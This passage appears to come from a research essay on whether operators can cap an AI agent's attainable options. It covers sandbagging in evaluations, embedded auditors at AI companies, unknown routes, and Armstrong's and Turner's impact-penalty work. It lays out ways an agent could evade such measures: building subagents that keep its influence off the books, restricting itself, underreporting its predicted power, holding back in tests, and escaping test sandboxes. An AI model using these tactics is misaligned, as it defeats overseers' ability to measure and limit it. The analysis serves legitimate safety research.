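The second inequality depends on the proxy. If the real market has an exchange that sells log-in details by the hundred and the simulated one doesn't, 26 is too low, even if the testers did their work well.

An auditor can't observe in advance how the agent will behave after release or what its future users will do with it, so the auditor tests a stand-in. The first inequality depends on the assumption that the stand-in is at least as able as whatever it replaces. When the worry is misuse, the stand-in is a *red team*, a group of testers who act as attackers. A hundred full-time specialists probably have more skill and more time than any lone criminal, and they can use the same published techniques.

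This assumption becomes much less plausible once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because no red team can match years of work by everyone who might improve it. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the auditor can repeat the evaluation whenever techniques advance. Each result then has to hold only until the next evaluation, unless someone steals the model.

When the worry is about the agent itself, the stand-in is a version of the same agent that does its best at the task. An ordinary version may do worse in a test than it would later, because it may refuse a harmful request, imitate how a person would do the job, or hold back on purpose. Testers can remove most refusals by using a version that its developer trained to comply with every request. Training the agent on tasks like those in the test can remove other kinds of underperformance, but only under three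 conditions.

Training may not correct underperformance that shows up only in the test tasks. Suppose an auditor picks five of ten dangerous tasks at random for training and keeps the other five for the test. If the agent underperforms on just one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task is in the test half.

The scoring also has to penalise poor attempts, which human graders may not recognise when the agent is better at the task than they are. Training on human demonstrations has a similar weakness, since an agent that can make thousands of quick attempts may do worse if it learns to work like a person.

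Finally, the training has to be enough to correct the fault. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them. Even the most training the auditor can afford may not bring out an ability that appears only after an agent has worked on something for a month.

Testers can check their elicitation by making a model underperform and seeing whether they can restore its original score. This is useful evidence, but it covers only abilities they had already seen.

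A best elicited score is therefore a lower bound on what the agent could attain, like the value of any plan that a search finds. It is also an upper bound only if the assumption about the stand-in holds. Either bound applies only to the outcome that the auditor chose to measure, so a bound on break-ins doesn't limit the agent's chance of hiring a stranger. An operator who wants to cap an average over many goals would have to repeat the four steps for each goal. EELMA doesn't need a list of outcomes, but it doesn't try to find the agent's best performance.

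### The access auditors have in late 2026

An auditor needs only records of an agent's behaviour to run EELMA, but building a good stand-in takes much more, usually including permission to train the model. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It argues that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while a developer is using the model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model. Both points apply to attainable options, since an agent inside an AI company may be able to reach internal systems that are closed to a released one.

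In autumn 2026 two developers began letting auditors work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

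OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including saved versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table lists what auditors at the two companies are examining.

| Auditor | Company | Subject |
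|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, with employee-like access |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring systems |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would detect it |
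| Transluce | OpenAI | How well internal tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training |

The terms at OpenAI are narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved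 in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He also quotes a condition Apollo Research accepted, that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently.

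Outsiders who get access to a company may also have too little time to use it. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

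None of this access rests on a legal right to test a model. Tom's Guide describes the oversight as voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and publish. Leading developers promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to use outside auditors or evaluators, but that commitment is also voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry, and ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls a loss of control. Investigations and lawsuits can uncover documents after an incident, but they don't give auditors a standing right to run tests before one.

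No company has publicly asked these auditors to estimate attainable options. Most of the work at OpenAI concerns what models tend to do and whether safeguards would catch it. METR can run elicitation experiments there, but they concern misaligned behaviour in one training run. The nearest thing to a study of attainable options is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes it as a study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. METR concluded that models at all four companies could start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission. This finding is about what agents could bring about if they tried, but it covers only one kind of outcome and doesn't give operators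 a number to compare with a cap.

In October, METR asked that outside experimenters ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones describes METR's proposal for alignment assessments as an attempt to understand the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause, which is close to asking what those agents could bring about. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's assessment at the company would be "less expansive" than the proposal.

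## The view that no estimate covers routes nobody has thought of

The agent's own predictions, a model that people build and a test in a copied market can all miss the online exchange. Sceptics about capping options think this problem can't be solved, because any estimate of what the agent could do leaves out the routes that nobody has thought of. More work on the model can shrink the error, but people still can't tell how much is left.

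### Why omissions lower the estimate

Suppose a model is correct about every plan except those that use a missing route, which it treats as failures. Then it never rates a plan above its true chance of success, and so

best chance in the model ≤ best chance in the world

An estimate can be far too low even if each route it leaves out is unlikely to work. Suppose an agent has 25 ways of getting into a company's accounts. Each works with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and the agent can try them all. A model that includes only five of them puts the chance of getting in at 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23, but the true chance is 1 − 0.95²⁵ = 0.72.

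If an operator then closes the five known routes, the estimate falls to 0 and the true chance falls to 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The agent is a little safer, but the error has grown from 0.50 to 0.64. Acting on the model tends to increase the error in this way, because the routes left open are the ones the model lacks.

Models also leave out obstacles, such as a bank's fraud checks, which makes the estimate too high. But an agent that meets an obstacle can switch to its next-best plan. If its two best plans have 0.5 and 0.45 chances of success, leaving out an obstacle that blocks the first makes the estimate too high by only 0.05, while leaving out a route that always works would make it too low by 0.5. So an operator can't count on the two kinds of omission to cancel out.

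This argument shows the direction of the error but not its size. The sceptics also need a reason to think important routes are missing, and that reason is much weaker for a closed computer system than for an open marketplace.

### Routes that people could not list

The operator could have learned about the exchange by asking someone who trades there, but Carlsmith worries about routes that no amount of asking would uncover. He calls a plan for gaining power a superhuman strategy if people could not have come up with it themselves, or could not recognise it as a problem while an AI was carrying it out. He finds it extremely plausible that some strategies meet both conditions. The first condition alone is a problem for an estimate made in advance, because people cannot include a route in a model if they cannot think of it.

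According to Carlsmith, this is the main reason researchers have traditionally doubted that anyone could contain a very capable AI. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's prediction about such an AI: "sooner or later, it will out."

A list of routes can also fail when people could have thought of every route. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one protecting a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The defender realises that he can't block all of the vast number of ways to steal the painting, most of which look innocent until it is too late. Suppose there are 1,000 ways, the defender blocks 900, and the thief, who is no cleverer, thinks of ten at random. The chance that at least one of the ten is open is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

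Carlsmith still sees value in restricting an AI's options. He thinks it is most promising for earlier systems that fall short of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at all intellectual work. These systems have fewer superhuman strategies to choose from, and if people could at least detect all of them, the problem as he frames it would disappear. He adds that an AI's abilities are likely to be uneven, so a system that is ordinary in most respects might still find a strategy that people miss. For a superintelligence, he expects that people would need trustworthy superhuman help to foresee and block its strategies. Blocking only some of them could still matter, because a lower chance of success makes an attempt less attractive.

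His qualification is less useful for a cap than for other restrictions. Someone who can recognise a theft in progress may be able to stop it, but setting a cap requires a figure before the theft begins. The museum example involves only human skill, so an estimate can miss routes even when the agent is no more capable than its operator.

The AI agents that got out of supposedly sealed tests in 2026 had at least one way out that their developers had missed, although a more careful check might have found it.

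### A perfect record and a wrong model

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can be exactly right about everything an agent has done and still be wrong about what the agent could do. Correctly predicting the result of every purchase for years may earn a model some trust, but it doesn't show an operator that the model is right about what else the agent could do.

The proof uses a world with three actions and two steps. The agent's first action leads to a good state or a bad one. At the second step, the good state gives a reward of c and the bad state gives nothing. According to the agent's world model, all three actions lead to the bad state. In fact, the first always leads to the bad state, the second leads to the good state with an unknown probability, and the third always leads to the good state. The agent compares only the first two actions, finds a tie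 and takes the first. It ends up in the bad state, as the model predicted, and does the same in every later episode. The model has been right about everything the agent has tried, but its estimate of the best possible return is 0, when the true value is c.

Zhu and colleagues use this world to study blame. When an agent loses a reward of c, they ask how much of the loss comes from its way of choosing and how much from its world model. The answer depends on the second action's unknown probability, which has no effect on the record. Any method that relies on the record therefore has a worst-case error of at least c/2, which is no better than always guessing the midpoint. This remains true even with infinitely many episodes, or if the agent runs many simulations before it acts, because every simulation uses the same wrong model.

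The construction applies to attainable options if the third action's result is also unknown. The best possible return could then be c or 0, and the record would be the same either way.

The purchasing agent could be in the same position. Suppose its operator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that some exchange sells log-in details for vouchers. The agent has made 10,000 purchases from ordinary shops and has never offered a voucher to anyone else. If a world with the exchange would produce this record with the same probability as a world without it, then by Bayes' rule

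odds after the record = odds before the record × 1

The chance is still 5 per cent, above the operator's earlier threshold of 1 per cent, and another 10,000 purchases of the same kind would not lower it.

Real records usually contain more clues than this. An exchange might raise the resale price of vouchers, or one of its sellers might email the agent, and either would change the odds. The theorem proves only that a long record can contain no evidence about untried actions.

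Trying the action does provide evidence. Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of small simulated worlds. The worlds in each pair shared a learned model and a record but differed in the result of one untried action. From the record alone, the method attributed failures correctly 50.25 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. With trials of that action, it was correct every time.

They also work out how many trials it takes to check a whole model. In a world with D states and m combinations of state and action, n trials of each combination give estimated probabilities that are all within

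a = √((D ln 2 + ln(4m/α)) / 2n)

of the truth, with probability at least 1 − α. For 16 states and four actions, an accuracy of 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence takes 982 trials of each of the 64 combinations, or about 63,000 in total. Ten yes-or-no facts and five actions take about 185 million. The testers must also be able to put the world back into any state as often as they like, which nobody can do with a marketplace.

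An even more basic obstacle is that nobody can try an action until someone has named it. The worlds in these experiments come with a complete list of four actions, but a purchasing agent's actions include every message it could write. The operator's list may include "send an email", but it won't include the particular email that would get the agent invited to the exchange.

### How a learner can keep a wrong model

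An agent that goes on learning may still never discover its mistakes. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Epistemic Traps*, adapting a theory by the economists Esponda and Pouzo about people who act sensibly on a wrong picture of the world. The agent acts, adopts whichever of its possible models best fits the resulting data, chooses its next action using that model, and repeats the process. A habit can last indefinitely if the data it produces best fit a model under which the same habit is the best choice.

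In their worked case, a chatbot can either flatter users by agreeing with them or be honest. Its model contains a single number, θ (theta). Flattery wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so the chatbot can't represent a user who likes both. Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that flattery really wins approval 60 per cent of the time and honesty 80 per cent. If the chatbot flatters in a share q of its replies, the value that fits its data best is

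θ = q × 0.6 + (1 − q) × (1 − 0.8)

Two chatbots face the same users, and each concludes from its own data that it is already doing the right thing. The one that always flatters arrives at θ = 0.6, infers that honesty would win approval only 40 per cent of the time, and goes on flattering. The one that is always honest arrives at θ = 0.2 and stays honest.

Trying honesty now and then doesn't necessarily stop the chatbot from flattering. With q = 0.8, it is honest in a fifth of its replies and wins approval for four in five of those. But θ is still 0.52, so flattery looks slightly better. Honesty looks better only when q falls below 0.75. In the worlds of Zhu and colleagues, trials removed the learner's ignorance because it could record what it found, but the model here has no way to express the result.

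A purchasing agent could make the same mistake if its model put cash and vouchers on a single scale. With the same figures, an agent that pays cash in four purchases out of five would estimate its chance of success with vouchers at 0.48, when the true chance is 0.8. A cap based on the agent's own estimate would include this error, and years of trading in the same way would not correct it.

The agent can also overestimate an option. Suppose cash works 30 per cent of the time and vouchers 40 per cent. After paying cash for a long time, the agent rates vouchers at 0.7 and switches to them. After using vouchers for a long time, it rates cash at 0.6 and switches back. Xu and colleagues show that such cycles can continue forever, so the agent's estimate of its options would depend on when the operator asked for it.

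A one-number model is much cruder than anything a modern AI system is likely to learn, and a model with separate figures for cash and vouchers would avoid both problems. Xu and colleagues report experiments with six families of language models, but these concern flattery, invented facts and deception, not estimates of what an agent could do. Their analysis shows that continued learning does not guarantee a correct model, but it does not establish how often real agents get stuck in this way, or on which routes.

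### An agent that acts on the worst case

The main reply to the sceptics, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), defines an agent that avoids doing new things unless it is very confident about the results. The paper does not try to list the missing routes. The agent gives each of many world models a degree of belief, which it updates as evidence arrives. Before acting, it adds models to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β (beta). It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among those models.

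In a hypothetical purchase that illustrates the effect, the agent can reorder from its usual shop or try an unfamiliar seller. The table gives the expected reward for each choice.

| World model | Belief | Usual shop | Unfamiliar seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller is reliable | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The seller is often late | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dealing with the seller ends all reward | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0 |

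An agent that averaged over its beliefs would expect 0.83 from the unfamiliar seller and would choose it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first two models, which together have a probability of 0.98. The worst case across these models is 0.7 for the usual shop and 0.3 for the unfamiliar seller, so the agent reorders from the usual shop. With β = 0.85, it would consider only the first model and try the unfamiliar seller.

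Such an agent would rarely explore on its own, so it sometimes lets a mentor, which can be a person or a program that people already trust, choose its action. At each step, the agent randomly draws one of its world models and one of its theories about how the mentor behaves, in proportion to its belief in each. It estimates how well the mentor would do in that world and defers if the estimate exceeds its own worst-case figure by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the estimate for the mentor is 0.9, the agent's worst-case figure is 0.7, and the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.1. It always defers when its best worst-case figure is zero.

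Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

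### The guarantee about unprecedented events

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event can be anything that a program could check from the agent's history and its next action, within set limits on time and memory. Nobody has to write the program or even think of the event. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at least

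1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true world model, and c × w is its initial belief in an altered copy of that model. The copy matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

Until the event happens, the true model and its copy make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other and the copy's share relative to the true model stays the same. The same fact made 10,000 purchases useless to the operator, but here it supports caution. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. The worst case for causing the event is then zero, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

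The guarantee can fail if misleading evidence reduces the agent's belief in the true model, because belief in the copy falls with it. The chance that belief in the true model ever drops to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k, which gives the bound.

Suppose w is 0.5 and c is one in a thousand. For a guarantee of 99 per cent, 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001, so β has to be at least 0.999995. The same setting covers every event for which c is at least one in a thousand, including events that nobody has named. But c can be much smaller for events that take a long program to describe. If each extra bit of program halves the agent's initial belief, an event that takes 30 extra bits has a c of about one in a billion, and β has to be within about five trillionths of 1. An operator can raise β to cover more events, but nobody can work out c for an event that nobody has thought of, so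 the operator can't tell whether β is high enough to cover it.

The mentor doesn't have to recognise a dangerous plan. Cohen and Hutter note that people might fail to see where a complicated series of actions was leading, yet would be unlikely to take the same actions by accident. Under similar conditions, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take. This partly answers Carlsmith's worry, because a human mentor is unlikely to carry out a strategy that no person could come up with. However, the guarantee doesn't cover what the mentor does. If a mentor traded a voucher for log-in details without realising the danger, that trade would have a precedent, and the guarantee about first occurrences would no longer prevent the agent from repeating it.

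### Why the guarantee does not supply a number for a cap

Cohen and Hutter describe their agent as an ideal and say computing its choices is feasible only with very simple sets of models. Even their approximate algorithm considers every possible history up to a planning horizon. Suppose there are 100 combinations of action, observation and reward at each step. With γ = 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.1, the algorithm has to look 22 steps ahead, which gives 10⁴⁴ histories. A computer that processed a billion histories a second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years for one decision. Cohen and Hutter hope practical approximations will keep the same properties, but do not present one for a powerful agent.

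The proofs also assume that the true world is among the models the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter can make this a mild assumption by including every world model that a computer could in principle simulate, but nobody can calculate with such a set. A set small enough to calculate with may leave out the true world, as in the analysis by Xu and colleagues. The safety proof would then not apply. The altered copies that make the agent cautious would be copies of false models, and later evidence could rule them out along with the originals.

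The results about the mentor hold only in the long run, and there is no limit on how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that guarantees on total losses are impossible in general because some worlds contain traps, mistakes an agent can never recover from. A purchasing agent with a very high β might therefore ask about almost every order for years. Cohen and Hutter give informal reasons to expect better. People often overlook patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, and an agent with β = 0.99 could use them.

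Even a practical version would restrict what the agent does without reducing what it could do. An agent that declines to trade its vouchers could still trade them. Someone who stole the agent and lowered β could use all of its options.

If an operator used the pessimistic agent's worst-case step to make the estimate, the estimate would rise to its maximum when β was close enough to 1, and no agent would pass. The worst case for a cap is the plausible model that gives the agent the most options. For every untried action, there is a model in which that action lets the agent achieve anything, and a record without the action can't rule this model out. The loosest relaxed models have the same problem. The pessimistic agent can avoid the action, but an estimate of attainable options has to include it whether or not the agent would take it.

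## Whether an agent can lower its measured options and keep its influence

An estimate that misses routes is too low by accident. A cap also gives the agent something to gain from a low estimate, because a low figure keeps it running, and a penalty creates a similar incentive. This incentive can distort a self-estimate in three ways. The agent can change its situation so that the measure gives a low figure while it keeps its influence elsewhere. It can report a lower figure than it predicts. Or, without any intent to deceive, its planning can favour plans whose option value it underestimates.

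The table uses invented figures for a purchasing agent with a cap of 0.4. The last column covers both the agent and anything it has started, such as a second program.

| What the agent does | Reports | Predicts | True value, agent alone | True value, with what it set going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its influence elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Misreports | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Picks a plan it underestimates | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

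The agent passes in all three cases, but checking its honesty would catch only the misreport. A perfect world model would correct the underestimate of the plan, but it would not help if the agent has moved its influence elsewhere, because every figure about the agent alone is already correct.

### Armstrong's two robots

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent can move its influence elsewhere. A robot on a grid moves one square per turn and earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The auxiliary goal is to have a red button pressed. The measured value is how well the robot could achieve that goal if it tried, discounted by a factor of γ for each turn needed. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, when the robot is eight steps from the red button, and 0.9 when it is one step away.

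The robot starts eight steps from the red button, and the penalty applies whenever its value rises above 0.43, the value it would have had if it had never moved. A short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one, so taking it would raise the value to 0.9. A long, winding corridor to the blue button stays at least eight steps from the red one. If the penalty is heavy, the robot takes the long corridor, as its designers intended.

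But parts for a second robot are lying nearby. The first robot can assemble them, stay where it is, and let the second robot walk down the short corridor. At one point the second robot is one step from the red button. The formula measures only what the first robot could do, and the first robot is still eight steps away, so the value stays at 0.43.

| Plan | Turns to the blue button | Discounted reward | Highest measured value |
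|---|---|---|---|
| Walk the short corridor | About 9 | About 0.39 | 0.9 |
| Walk the long corridor | 28 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Spend 5 turns building a second robot, which walks the short corridor | 14 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The figure of five turns for building is invented, but the plan beats the long corridor as long as building takes fewer than 19 turns. In a variant without the one-way door beside the blue button, even the long corridor ends too close to the red button, so building a second robot can bring a lower penalty than any other way of pressing the blue button.

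The trick works only if the first robot gives up control of the second. If the first robot could shout "go south" and the second obeyed, it could have the red button pressed almost at once, and its own measured value would jump to 0.9. It therefore programs the second robot before attaching the legs, and makes the program hard to change. An agent with one fixed goal loses very little by this, since the second robot pursues the same goal, but an agent that wanted to keep its plans flexible would lose some of that flexibility.

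Measuring what both robots could do together could fix this, but it requires defining what counts as a second agent, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can do this in general. The second robot could be a simple machine that only rolls forward, or even a boulder. A rolling boulder can't decide to turn, so it makes no sense to ask how soon it could reach the red button if it did, yet it would press the blue button just as well. Similarly, a purchasing agent could leave behind a standing order or a prepaid contract, which have no options of their own.

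Having someone other than the agent make the estimate doesn't solve this problem either. If people built a separate world model and used it to estimate what the first robot could do, they would also get 0.43, which is the correct value.

### Why gains and losses of power come out differently

The second robot still has to stay off the red button. If it headed for the button, the first robot's best way of getting it pressed would be to wait, and the first robot's measured value would climb from 0.43 towards 1. So a rule against being *able* to press the button now only forbids pressing it, which is a much weaker restriction.

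Penalties on losses are harder to evade. In another of Armstrong's grids, the robot starts 15 steps from the red button, which gives it a value of 0.21, and the second robot can move only if the first gives up its legs. If the second robot then ignores orders, the first can no longer get the button pressed, so its value drops to 0 and it is penalized for the loss. To avoid the penalty, it has to build a robot that obeys, which preserves the ability the penalty was meant to protect. Armstrong concludes that subagents, which are agents built by another agent, let an agent become stronger than such a penalty would allow, but not weaker. He thinks this undermines attainable utility preservation more than relative reachability, because only attainable utility preservation was meant to limit the agent's power.

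Turner counts gains and losses together, which makes the trick harder but still possible. The first robot then needs a helper that will press the red button on request, but only after exactly eight turns. Armstrong compares this to a person whose measured goal is holding cash. The person could spend all their cash and carry a bank card to draw more at any time.

A cap has the weakness this result describes, because it forbids high values and ignores low ones. An agent under a cap can therefore reduce its own abilities without limit. Armstrong's general point is that an agent can evade a measure of what it could do in future by restricting its own future actions, and this doesn't require a second agent. For example, a robot that disables its ability to turn while walking can go straight down the short corridor, because it could no longer turn off towards the red button. A penalty on losses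 would penalize the robot for the lost ability, but a cap would not.

Suppose a purchasing agent irrevocably orders a broker to buy all the office paper in the city. The agent now has less money, so its chances of hiring a stranger or obtaining computing power fall, which lowers its measured option value. But its effect on the city's paper supply has grown. The measure would include the effect of the broker's purchases only if paper were among the measured goals.

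Turner's usual baseline, doing nothing at the current step, restricts the second robot even less. It can be programmed to wait two turns and then do anything. The wait leaves the first robot time to walk straight to the red button, so building the second one doesn't change the measured value. From then on the first robot does nothing, which matches the baseline, so every later penalty is zero. Comparing the two situations several turns ahead can restore part of the restriction. If the look-ahead assumes that the first robot will act, the second robot can be programmed to behave well only in that case. Assuming that the first robot will do nothing prevents this, because that is what it actually does.

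These examples are all toy worlds with one auxiliary goal. Armstrong grants that a large set of auxiliary goals would impose many constraints at once, but notes that an agent in the real world also has far more actions available. The agent also needs only to reduce its penalty, not eliminate it. His construction proves that the loophole exists, but it doesn't show how large the loophole is when there are hundreds of goals or how clever an agent must be to find it.

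### Turner's revised penalty

Turner accepted that a very capable agent could game the auxiliary goals. In his own example, the only auxiliary goal is survival, and the agent builds a machine that monitors it. Whenever the agent starts acting to survive, the machine holds its chance of survival at the original level. The agent's measured ability to survive never changes, but its ability to do its main job can grow without limit. In response, Turner made four changes to the penalty in early 2020, each meant to correct a fault in the previous version.

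In a small invented example, an agent earns a one-time reward of 1 for getting a parcel, which takes three steps: choosing a shop, ordering and collecting. With γ = 0.9, its attainable utility V is 0.81 before the first step, 0.9 before the second, 1 before the third, and 0 once it has the parcel. The table gives the penalty for each step in multiples of λ.

| Version of the penalty | Choosing | Ordering | Collecting |
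|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal as the auxiliary goal | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Immediate reward ignored | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| Rescaled | 1.11 | 1.11 | 10 |
| Increases only | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0 |

**Using the main goal.** Turner replaced the auxiliary goals with the agent's own main goal:

penalty = λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)| / Q(s, nothing)

Q now refers to the main goal, which closes the gap that the survival machine exploited. An agent gains power to do better at its main goal, and doing so now also raises the quantity in the penalty. Turner expected this to deal with subagents too, because a helper that kept the penalty at zero would have to stop the agent from improving at its main goal. The agent would then have little reason to build the helper.

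**Ignoring immediate reward.** Q includes the reward for the current step, so the agent incurs a penalty just for doing its job. Suppose a different agent can earn a point at every step by working, and its future prospects are worth 10 whether or not it works now. Working is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and idling is worth 9, so the penalty for working is 0.11λ. Turner therefore compared only the expected attainable utility in the next state, F(a) after the action and F(nothing) after idling. Both are 10 for this agent, so the penalty is zero.

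**Rescaling.** The divisor Q(s, nothing) grows as the agent becomes more powerful, which makes the penalty shrink when it matters most. Comparing with a single idle step also barely penalises an agent for avoiding a shutdown, as in the off-switch test. Turner changed the divisor to V(s) − Q(s, nothing), the amount the agent gives up by idling for one step:

penalty = λ × |F(a) − F(nothing)| / (V(s) − Q(s, nothing))

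An agent near its best possible performance loses little by idling, so the divisor is small and even a slight gain in power brings a large penalty.

When a reward can be collected only once, finishing the job reduces the reward the agent can still obtain. Collecting the parcel lowers V from 1 to 0, and the rescaled formula gives this a penalty of 10λ. Turner's last version penalises only increases, replacing the absolute difference with max(F(a) − F(nothing), 0), so finishing the job is not penalised. An agent can also choose a less ambitious plan without being penalised for the ability it gives up.

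Turner tested the final formula on the off-switch gridworld from his earlier experiments. The old learning agent disabled its switch and completed the task whenever λ was 1 or less. With the final formula, the agent did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

The formula heavily penalizes any job that takes preparation. In the parcel example, the penalties for the first two steps total 1.11λ + 0.9 × 1.11λ = 2.11λ, and the parcel is worth 0.81 at the start, so the agent does the job only if λ is below 0.38. For a job of 20 steps, λ would have to be below about 0.014. Victoria Krakovna raised a similar objection, that such an agent would probably either do nothing or simply pursue its reward, depending on λ. She added that the penalty can't prevent side effects that have nothing to do with power. An AI system that designs viruses in a laboratory would be penalized for reading biology textbooks,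 which make it better at its job, but not for letting a virus escape and start a pandemic.

Turner agreed that critics had good arguments against these particular formulas. He still gave a 65 per cent probability that, for superhuman agents, penalising gains on the agent's own goal is better than penalising gains on other goals. He has since added a more basic reservation, that treating a reward function as an agent's goal is a misconception about how training works. The exchange with Armstrong therefore concerns only agents that plan to maximise a formula.

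The first change gives up too much for an operator with a cap. The purchasing agent's chance of delivering office supplies was 0.9 with or without the online exchange, so a measure based only on that main job would miss everything else the agent could do through the exchange.

Armstrong, for his part, found that the loophole survived all four changes. Once a subagent exists, the first agent can do nothing forever and pay no penalty. It can also avoid paying while it builds the subagent. Suppose building takes five turns and the subagent then needs nine to press the blue button. The agent programs it to hold its builder back for one turn if it is finished on time, and to start at once if it is a turn late. Whether the agent keeps building or pauses for a turn, the button gets pressed after 15 turns, for a value of 0.21. Building is no better than idling in the agent's own predictions, so the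 penalty is zero. (Building must be close to the best plan but not exactly the best. If no action beat idling, Turner's rule would have the agent do nothing.)

Armstrong traced this to an agent's freedom to restrict its own future actions, which lets it redefine what it could attain. Turner basically agreed and wondered whether some design would remove the agent's incentive to restrict itself in this way.

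### Reporting less than it predicts

In Armstrong's examples, the agent does not falsify its figures. An agent under a cap could get around it more simply by predicting one number and giving its operator another. This is possible because a cap requires somebody to read a figure, whereas Turner's penalty involves no separate report that the agent could falsify.

A low figure does not by itself show that an agent misreported it. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, an AI researcher, explains a definition of deception that compares an agent's behaviour with a reference policy. How wrong a person would have been under the reference policy serves as a baseline for judging how far the agent caused that person's false belief. His definition concerns people who overestimate how well an agent has done, but with a cap, the concern is that people will underestimate what the agent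 could do.

Suppose a purchasing agent knows about the exchange, predicts an option value of 0.725 and reports 0.275. The operator's error is 0.45. The reference policy is to report what the agent predicts, which would have made the error zero, so the agent caused all of it. A second agent has never heard of the exchange, and it both predicts and reports 0.275. The operator's error is again 0.45, but the reference policy would not have reduced it, so this agent has not deceived anyone.

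An operator can apply this test only by finding out what the agent actually predicts. Reading the figure directly from the agent's network would prevent the agent from misstating it, but the figure could still be wrong. The agent may not need predictions about auxiliary goals to do its job, so those predictions could become very inaccurate without hurting its performance.

### Selecting plans that look weak

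An honest agent with accurate predictions on average can still produce a figure that is far too low, simply by choosing. Suppose it considers 100 plans, and every one of them would leave it with a true option value of 0.5. Its estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so

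average lowest estimate = 0.5 − 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

An agent that prefers plans with low option value would pick that plan and report 0.25 in good faith, when the true figure is 0.5. The more plans it considers, the lower the reported figure will be.

| Plans considered | Average lowest estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
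| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.5 |

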